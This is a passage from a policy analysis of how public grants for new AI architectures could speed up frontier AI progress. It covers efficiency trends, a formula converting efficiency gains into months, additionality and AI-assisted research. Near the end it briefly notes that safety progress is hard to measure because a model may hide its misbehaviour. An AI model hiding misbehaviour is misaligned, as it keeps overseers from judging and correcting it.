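At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to computation. This doesn't make efficiency unimportant, because in their statistical model a tenfold gain in efficiency raises a score exactly as much as ten times the computation does. Computation dominated because it grew so much more, by a factor of nearly 5,000 in their data. (That figure probably overstates the pace, since their starting point was Llama 2 70B, and the stronger GPT-4 was already out by then.)

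### Architectures whose advantage grows with scale

If Ho and colleagues' 2024 trend is right, language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions responsible. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements, such as better ways of adjusting a network's weights during training, and measured how much computation each saved. Most cut computation by less than half. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a model 21.7 times as efficient as the older design, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient.

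The older design was the LSTM, a recurrent network that researchers widely used for language before the transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with model size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They estimate a 77-fold advantage at the scale of 2017's models. The smaller improvements that came after 2017 helped large and small models about equally.

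Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 2023 budgets and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Moving from the LSTM to an early transformer contributed 352-fold, and a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more text contributed another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added.

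The figure of 352 relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results come from even smaller models. Epoch AI describes the extrapolation to frontier scale as heroic. Someone who spent years tuning large LSTMs, as companies have done with transformers, might also have narrowed the gap. The finding that the gap widens across the tested sizes is better supported than the figure of 352.

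If the finding holds, architecture research is a bet on the rare kind of change that has mattered most, and a funder's early tests can mislead. SPRIND's first stage and the British labs' first months allow only for fairly small models. An architecture that showed an eightfold gain there might be the transformer's equivalent and bring a far larger gain at the scale of a frontier company. Early tests can also make an architecture look better than it is, because plenty of ideas work on small models and fail on large ones.

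However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that recent algorithms may favour large training runs because companies kept enlarging their runs and looked for methods to suit them. Researchers with a small, fixed amount of computation might instead find methods that suit small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Such methods would help a small public lab more than a frontier developer, but SPRIND's scaling milestones give its teams less reason to look for them.

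### Turning an efficiency gain into months

A one-off gain in efficiency does at once what the normal growth of effective compute would have done in time. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, so that after t years it has grown by g^t. A gain of k is worth as many years of growth as it takes for g^t to equal k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln k / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) reports that training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, effective computation grows by a factor of g = 5 × 3 = 15 a year. A method that halved the computation needed would then save ln 2 / ln 15 of a year, or about 3.1 months, and one that cut it tenfold would save about 10.2 months.

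These inputs are illustrative, and the table shows the results for other inputs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in hardware performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and rounds the result down to tenfold a year. The last row shows the result if growth in frontier companies' computation slows to 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast Epoch AI says the total computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing.

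| Assumed growth per year | g | Time saved by a 2x gain | Time saved by a 10x gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x, efficiency 3x | 15 | 3.1 months | 10.2 months |
| Compute 5x, efficiency 6x (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 30 | 2.4 months | 8.1 months |
| Compute 5x, efficiency 10x (Epoch AI's best guess) | 50 | 2.1 months | 7.1 months |
| Both together 10x (*From AGI to ASI*) | 10 | 3.6 months | 12.0 months |
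| Compute 2.5x, efficiency 3x | 7.5 | 4.1 months | 13.7 months |

The estimates of time saved vary less than the inputs because the formula uses logarithms. The faster AI is already improving, the less time a breakthrough saves.

Growth in training computation could well slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that companies have been lengthening their runs about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. It expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that the leading companies have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on for ever. If growth does slow, a given breakthrough will bring dangerous capabilities forward by more than it would today.

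Most projects fail. If a project has a 1% chance of producing the tenfold gain, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else would have produced it in time to matter, the expected acceleration is 1% of 50% of 10.2 months, or about a day and a half. For a programme with ten such projects, it is about two weeks. Both probabilities are invented. If a particular team had a 10% chance instead, its expected acceleration would be ten times as large.

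The day and a half is an average of two possible outcomes. The project has a 199 in 200 chance of making no difference to the frontier and a 1 in 200 chance of bringing it forward by ten months. If each month of preparation is worth about the same, the average is a fair summary. But if regulators need at least six months to respond to a new danger, losing ten months at once is much worse than losing a day and a half two hundred times.

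### Where the formula fails

The threefold yearly gain is made up of discoveries, some of which came from publicly funded research. The formula may therefore count the grant's result twice, once as a breakthrough and once as part of the trend. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) makes the stronger argument that the field has to keep finding efficiency gains just to maintain its pace, because each further improvement from scale requires more resources than the last. On that view, the trend would not continue without some breakthroughs.

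If somebody else would have made the same discovery later, a grant can't bring frontier advances forward by more time than it brings forward the discovery itself, even if the formula gives a larger number. Suppose a grant produces the tenfold gain in January and a company would otherwise have found it in July. The frontier is ahead of its old path for six months and then returns to it. A capability that developers would have reached during those months can arrive up to six months early, but one they would have reached two years later arrives when it would have anyway, unless the temporary lead sped up other research.

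A breakthrough brings frontier advances forward by less when it applies to only part of a developer's work. The memory module in the hypothetical grant would save a developer 18% or 72% of its total computation, depending on how much of its work involves long inputs. An 18% saving is a gain of 1.22, which by the formula moves the frontier forward by about four weeks instead of 10.2 months. A 72% saving is a gain of about 3.6 and moves it forward by 5.6 months. The developer also has to wait for its next training run, and may decide that rewriting its software isn't worth the effort.

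The formula also treats k as fixed, which is wrong for any architecture whose advantage grows with scale. A reviewer who used the transformer's 7.9-fold gain on small models and assumed that g was 15 would have predicted a saving of about nine months. Using the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate at 2017's scale gives 19 months. The difference would keep growing as developers built larger models.

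The most serious failure occurs with breakthroughs that change the growth rate. Suppose a new architecture makes further improvements easier to find, so that efficiency rises fourfold a year instead of threefold, and g, the yearly growth factor of effective compute, goes from 15 to 20. A level of effective compute that was three years away would then arrive about three and a half months early, and one that was six years away would arrive about seven months early. The time saved grows with the distance to the goal, so it has no upper limit.

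A single idea may already have sped up frontier progress. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the capability of leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, which they connect with the arrival of reasoning models. But the first such models came out only in September 2024, five months after the apparent speedup began, and the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of tests on artificial data that had none. If one idea did nearly double the pace, treating it as a one-off gain would greatly understate its effect. Reasoning models came from a company and needed no new architecture, so they are more a reason to doubt the formula than to worry about public grants.

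### Private money for new architectures

Companies neglect alternatives to the transformer less than they used to, although governments give that neglect as one reason for these programmes. Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, announced in March 2026 that it had raised about $1 billion to develop world models as an alternative to language models. This is several times the combined funding of the German and British programmes.

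Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started after leaving that company, had raised $3 billion by November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Little is known about what it is building, so the share of the money going to new architectures is unknown. Sutskever said in the interview that the years of scaling were giving way to another "age of research". The frontier companies also change their own designs, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra, but they don't publish what they spend on this.

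A grant speeds up a discovery less when private companies are already funding the same idea. Suppose companies working on a design would need two years on average to make it work, with the same chance of success every month. A government then funds another team that would need 20 years on average by itself. Together they would need about 1.8 years on average, so the grant brings the discovery forward by roughly two months. If the companies were barely interested and would also have needed 20 years on average, the same team would halve the expected wait to ten years.

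In the second case, a tenfold gain would still bring frontier advances about ten months sooner, not ten years, because the size of the gain limits the time saved. But the grant would be responsible for nearly all of those months, compared with at most two, on average, in the first case.

A public grant can also attract private money, as SPRIND intends. If that money would otherwise have gone to a different AI architecture, the grant mainly changes the direction of research. If it would have gone to property or biotechnology, the grant increases the total effort in AI, and its effect on frontier AI could be much larger than you would expect from its size.

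### What public research spending adds elsewhere

Economists have measured additionality in other fields, where they could find grants that depended partly on luck. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied medical research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Panels of scientists rank applications within their own speciality, but separate institutes with separate budgets fund research on different diseases. One application can therefore be funded while another of similar quality is not, because of how the rankings and budgets happen to line up. By comparing research areas that gained or lost money in this way, the economists estimated that an extra $10 million led to between two and three more patents by private companies. This estimate is net of any private research that the public money replaced.

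Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Only some states top up these grants, so similar firms receive different amounts for reasons unrelated to their ideas. For every patent the recipients produced, other inventors produced about three more by learning from the recipients' work. About 60% of this spillover stayed in the United States, and much of it was in technologies quite different from the ones the department meant to support.

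Both studies suggest that public research money can be large enough and fast enough to affect what companies do. In Myers and Lanahan's study, about two-fifths of the spillover went abroad, even though the recipients were American firms that could patent their work. That is awkward for a government that wants a national lead, and the share going abroad may be higher for Britain's labs, which are supposed to publish their work.

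Both studies are harder to apply to the pace of frontier AI. A patent count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer, and an estimate for hundreds of grants is a poor guide to the effect of the one that might matter. AI companies also rely heavily on published papers and trade secrets, which patents don't capture. Several frontier developers are often working on the same problem, whereas a drug company that reads about a new protein may have no rival close behind. Additionality may therefore be lower in AI than in medicine, at least for ideas that are already popular.

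### AI-assisted research inside companies

Companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, which changes both the size of a gain and how much of it would not have happened without the funding. People disagree about how much faster these companies now work. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed the case Anthropic made in a February 2026 risk report. It found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research alone.

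Later evidence points to a real acceleration. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR published an argument by Thomas Kwa, the former MIRI researcher, that under standard economic assumptions this increase would make individual researchers more than twice as productive. According to a summary by the non-profit Globaia, METR more recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI was responsible for some 80% of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times the earlier one, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

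If AI speeds up companies' own search for new methods, a grant adds less to what they would have found anyway. If a developer would have taken a year to find a method and AI lets it do so in six months, a grant that produces the method today saves at most six months. Faster progress also reduces the saving in the formula. If companies doubled their pace of algorithmic improvement, efficiency would rise ninefold a year (two threefold gains) and g would be 45. A tenfold breakthrough would then save about seven months instead of ten.

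AI assistance could also make spillover faster and more likely. S4 took about four years to get from a university paper to commercial hybrids, partly because engineers had to notice the idea, rewrite it for their own systems and test it. A company with thousands of AI agents could test every new architecture in the month its paper appeared, including obscure ones from small laboratories that would previously have failed because nobody at a large company had time to try them.

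A more efficient architecture could then speed up the research itself. If a model takes a tenth of the computing power to run, a company can run ten times as many copies of it to do AI research on the same chips, and they may find the next improvement sooner. According to Epoch AI's review, this feedback loop keeps accelerating if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency, but dies out if efficiency less than doubles. Existing estimates range from below double to above it.

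The supply of computation may limit the loop. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that researchers can't identify the most valuable architectures without large experiments, and adding AI researchers doesn't provide the chips to run them. Ho therefore doubts that an explosion of this kind will happen, though he doesn't rule it out. But if large experiments are the bottleneck, a method that reduces the computation they need is worth more to a frontier company than its effect on any single model would suggest.

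Safety research might not speed up as much. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that progress in safety is harder to measure, because a model may hide its misbehaviour, and that research is harder to automate when nobody can easily check the results. They want companies to track how much AI helps safety teams and other teams separately. Without these figures, a funder can't tell whether losing a month today means losing one month of safety work or several.

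### Funding what companies neglect

EPSRC sensibly wants to avoid work that companies already do, since there is little point in paying for research that will happen anyway, and a backup architecture is most valuable when nobody else is developing one. But if the area really is neglected, the grant is also responsible for more of any spillover. The dispute over RLHF raised the same problem. A supporter can't credit the grant with the safety benefits while dismissing the spillover as inevitable, unless there is a reason to treat the two differently.

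Additionality, the share of a result that is due to the grant, often scales a project's benefits and harms alike. Suppose a successful project would bring 30 units of safety benefit and 20 units of harm from spillover. The grant is worth one unit if 10% of the result is due to it, and nine units if 90% is. If the harm is 40 units, the grant is worth minus one or minus nine. When the work is neglected, more of the result is due to the grant, which makes the net benefit or harm larger but doesn't change whether the project is a good idea. A low estimate of additionality, such as the 50% in the example above, is therefore a reason to expect both less harm from spillover and less safety benefit.

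The harm from funding a new architecture can take less further work than the benefits. A frontier developer may need only one paper to borrow a more efficient layer. A working backup needs years of training runs, software, outside testing and customers, most of which cost far more than the original research. If the government pays for the paper and nobody pays for the rest, the research can speed up frontier AI without producing a backup. A funder that can't commit money to the later stages, or find somebody who will, has a weaker safety case for funding the original research.
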